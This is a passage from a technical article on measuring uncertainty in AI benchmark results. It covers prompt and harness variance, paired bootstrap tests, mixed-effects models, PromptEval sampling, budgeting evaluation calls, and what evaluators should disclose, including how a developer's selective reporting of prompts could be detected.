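Pairing does not remove variation that affects one model more than the other. Messing estimated this variation for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks on which 17 models ran under six harnesses. A harness is the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools, and Messing treats it as a kind of prompt. The effects specific to each combination of model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these effects are independent, two equally good models tested in one harness would often differ by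 several points, and the margin of error on their difference is at least 9.7 points. The leaderboard's intervals, which cover only reruns of the same 89 tasks, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When the harness effect was included, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### The paired bootstrap in the marker study

In their study of visual markers, Feng and colleagues used a paired method to check whether a new marker really changed a model's accuracy. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. Theirs has four steps:

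1. Draw as many items as the benchmark contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the model's accuracy on those items with the default marker and with the new one.
3. Record the difference and repeat the process many times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences. If this interval excludes zero, the change is statistically significant.

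Each difference uses the same items for both markers, so an unusually easy sample doesn't favour either. The test is sound for a single marker, but each model has 16 markers. If no marker had any effect and the tests were independent, a model would still have at least one significant result 56% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain why all nine models have one. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests would reduce that 56% to at most 5%.

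Feng and colleagues also compare the two sources of variation in a ratio:

R = average over markers of Var(accuracy with default − accuracy with new marker) / Var(accuracy with default)

Both variances are over the bootstrap samples. Feng and colleagues interpret a ratio of 1 or more as a sign that changing the marker affects accuracy at least as much as choosing new test items. The formula doesn't quite support that reading, because the numerator measures how uncertain the difference is and not how large it is. Suppose a model is right on a share b of items only with the default marker and on a share c only with the new one. For that marker:

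R = (b + c − (b − c)²) / (p(1 − p))

Two hypothetical markers show the problem for a model with 70% accuracy on the default:

| Right only with default | Right only with new marker | Change in accuracy | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | none | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0% | −10 points | 0.43 |

The marker that lowers the model's score by ten points has the lower ratio. R mostly reflects how many items switch between right and wrong, so evaluators should report the average shift separately.

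The bootstrap also works for comparing models across prompts. In each repetition, the evaluator draws both items and prompts with replacement and calculates the difference between the models' scores on that draw. With only five prompts, the interval will be too narrow, because resampling five scores understates their variance by a fifth.

Feng and colleagues advise evaluators to treat models as effectively tied when their intervals overlap substantially. This is safer than declaring a winner from a tiny lead, but V and W would also count as tied, even though V won with every prompt. The interval for the paired difference is a better test.

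### Mixed models and NIST AI 800-3

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. Generalised accuracy has a wider margin of error, because another sample of questions could have been easier or harder. According to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

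To estimate these quantities, the report uses generalised linear mixed models. A simple version for model m and item i is:

logit P(correct) = θ_m + b_i

Here logit(P) is the log-odds of P, θ_m is the model's ability and b_i is how easy the item is. The analysis treats the b_i as random draws from a distribution and estimates that distribution's variance. Keller and colleagues applied the approach to 22 models on three text benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

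The approach also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Despite the similar averages, they answered individual questions more consistently on the task about data tables than on the one about logical fallacies, while their scores varied more between the table questions.

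Neither component isolates the prompt. If an evaluator asks every question with the same prompt, its effect becomes part of each model's estimated ability, and no later analysis can separate them. For prompts to enter as a source of variance, the evaluator has to run every model with several prompts and add three terms:

logit P(correct) = θ_m + b_i + c_p + d_mp + e_ip

- c_p is the effect of prompt p on all models. It raises or lowers every score but has little effect on rankings.
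- d_mp is the extra effect of prompt p on model m. If it varies a lot, rankings depend on the prompt.
- e_ip is the extra effect of prompt p on item i, such as a marker that covers a small object.

The regression that Rosenthal and colleagues used for their 48 option formats had no term like d_mp, so it couldn't show how differently the models reacted to numeric labels. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses a larger statistical model that includes the agent's harness, or scaffold, and lets its effect differ between language models and benchmarks. The analysis covers 54 language models, 13 scaffolds and 29,923 results. A study of prompt sensitivity could use the same statistical model with prompts in place of scaffolds.

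The variances from such a model are on the log-odds scale, so how they translate into percentage points depends on accuracy. A prompt effect of 0.14 on this scale is about 3 points for a language model with 70% accuracy but only 0.7 points for one with 95%. A language model near 100% accuracy can therefore look steadier in percentage points even when the prompt affects it just as much on the log-odds scale.

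### Estimating many prompts from a few runs

Running 100 prompts on every item costs 100 times as much as running one. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues propose for estimating the whole distribution of scores, needs only a small part of that grid. It works as follows:

1. **Sampling.** The program picks a prompt with the fewest runs so far, then pairs it with one of the least-used items that it hasn't yet had. It repeats this until the budget runs out, which spreads the runs evenly.
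2. **Fitting.** It fits P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ_p − β_i))) to the results, where θ_p is how well prompt p works and β_i is the difficulty of item i. More elaborate versions predict θ_p from features of the prompt, such as its punctuation or a numerical representation of its text.
3. **Filling the gaps.** For each prompt, it keeps the observed answers and uses the fitted probabilities for the items that the prompt never had.
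4. **Summarising.** The estimated scores of all the prompts give the median, the extremes and any other percentile.

Suppose the model has answered 20 of 100 items under one prompt and got 15 of them right. If the fitted probabilities for the other 80 items average 0.70, the estimated score is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.71. The 20 observed answers alone would give 0.75, with a standard error of almost 10 points.

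Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method with 100 templates on MMLU and with more than 100 on two other benchmarks. They had the complete results, so they could compare each estimate with the true distribution. On MMLU, they report accurate percentiles across all 100 templates using about as many runs as two ordinary single-prompt evaluations, 98% fewer than the full grid. The median was often accurate with 200 runs per task, about 1% of the full grid. Extreme percentiles, which describe the best and worst cases, usually needed more. Every version of the method did much better than averaging each prompt's few observed answers.

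The same data show how averaging over subjects can hide prompt effects. Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first on MMLU overall with every template. Within single subjects, though, a model's scores with its best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points, and no template suited all models.

All three benchmarks were text-only, and nobody appears to have published a test of PromptEval on a multimodal benchmark. It might work less well there because, in its basic model, a good prompt helps on every item, but a different marker or image order may help on some images and hurt on others. Researchers who have already run dozens of prompts on a full multimodal benchmark could check this with little extra computation by hiding most of their results and comparing PromptEval's estimates from the rest with the complete scores.

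### A budget for a comparison

The number of calls is models × prompts × items × runs. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare four models and can afford 5,000 calls for each. Suppose also that a pilot gave a prompt standard deviation of 3 points and split the remaining variance of a single answer, 0.21, into 0.13 for items, 0.05 for item×prompt and 0.03 for runs. Messing's formula then gives these margins for each model's average:

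| Prompts | Items | Use of the 5,000 calls | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Every item five times with the same prompt | 6.5 |
| 1 | 5,000 | Every item once | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | Every item once with each prompt | 3.5 |
| 20 | 250 | Every item once with each prompt | 4.7 |
| 20 | 1,000 | Every item with five of the 20 prompts | 2.7 |

Repeating the same prompt is the worst use of the budget. The best design spreads 20 prompts evenly over all the items, as PromptEval does. Every model should get the same combinations of prompt and item so that the evaluator can calculate paired differences. Each prompt's score then rests on only 250 items and has a standard error of about 3 points, so an evaluator who needs precise scores for individual prompts should instead use five prompts with the full set of items.

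Testing the four models takes 20,000 calls in total. Rerunning one prompt unchanged on 500 items per model, to measure random variation, adds 2,000. At one cent per call, the comparison would cost $220, not counting the pilot or any search for better prompts.

Other benchmarks can need a different division of calls. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies the same things as the planned evaluation. A pilot with eight prompts, 100 items and two runs would take 1,600 calls per model. On MMLU, items accounted for most of the variance, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. Even so, asking every question three times with one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as a division based on the pilot. On a safety benchmark with LLM judges, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%, so extra judges were far more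 useful than extra prompts.

The small prompt effect on MMLU depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that didn't ask for a letter, because many responses to it stopped before the answer. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Messing therefore requires equivalent prompts to share the same answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. An evaluator comparing letter-only prompts with prompts that allow reasoning should report the two groups separately, because a single standard deviation across both would mainly reflect how many prompts of each kind the set contains.

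### What to publish

Li and colleagues propose a disclosure template called the GRID card. Several other templates have appeared recently, including *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which suggests a short summary format for general-purpose models. The table compares the GRID card with the information a reader would need in order to check a multimodal comparison.

| What to publish | Details | GRID card |
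|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | Full text, image positions and chat template, with one complete item for each model | Prompt template |
| Method of choosing them | Who wrote them, which data guided the choice, and the weights | The name of the set of configurations, and rules for including models |
| Number tried | Every prompt, including those dropped, with the search budget for each model | No field |
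| Image processing | Resolution, cropping, compression, video frames and marker style | No field |
| Settings and dates | Model version, interface, tools, reasoning effort, sampling, numerical precision and test dates | Sampling, worked examples, precision and a fingerprint of the model's weights |
| Scoring code | Code version, extraction rules and any judge's prompt | Scoring method |
| Scores for each prompt | One score per model and prompt, ideally with every answer | Lowest, average and highest score |
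| Rank stability | Paired differences with intervals, and the share of prompts with which each model wins | Average Kendall's τ between configurations |

The GRID card has one useful field that the list lacks, where evaluators state what they did not vary. For a multimodal benchmark, they might write that all images had the same compression and that they did not test other marker styles.

The scoring code needs its own entry because a benchmark's name doesn't identify the scoring method. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with the same nominal settings in three widely used evaluation packages. Its TruthfulQA scores differed by as much as 21.7 points, largely because the packages scored different things under the same name. A judge's prompt can also change the results. Maia Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 different prompts, and 36% of the prompts changed the ranking of four similar models.

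Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone can game their card by choosing a favourable set of configurations. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, for which its model averages 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and publishes only the best five. If luck in the choice of items plays no part, the published average will be about 73.6%, and a table of the five prompts and their scores would still look thorough.

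An outsider could detect this in two ways. If the developer published all 20 prompts before testing, the outsider can see that 15 scores are missing from the results. Otherwise, the outsider can write ten new prompts of the same kind and run them on the same items with the published code. The new prompts would average about 70%. If the developer had chosen five prompts honestly, their average would be 3.6 points or more above or below that of the new ones only about 3% of the time. The published scores would also vary about half as much as the new ones, because they all come from the top of the distribution. Neither result proves manipulation, since the new prompts may be worse, but the developer would have to explain the difference.

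Publishing an average over several prompts also reduces how much a developer can gain by reporting only the best of several model variants. In Messing's simulation of Chatbot Arena, a developer submits 27 equally good variants and reports the best. This raises the rating by 56 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale with one LLM judge and one prompt, but by 32 points with three judges and five prompts.

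Current reporting rarely allows such checks. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template or temperature. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.
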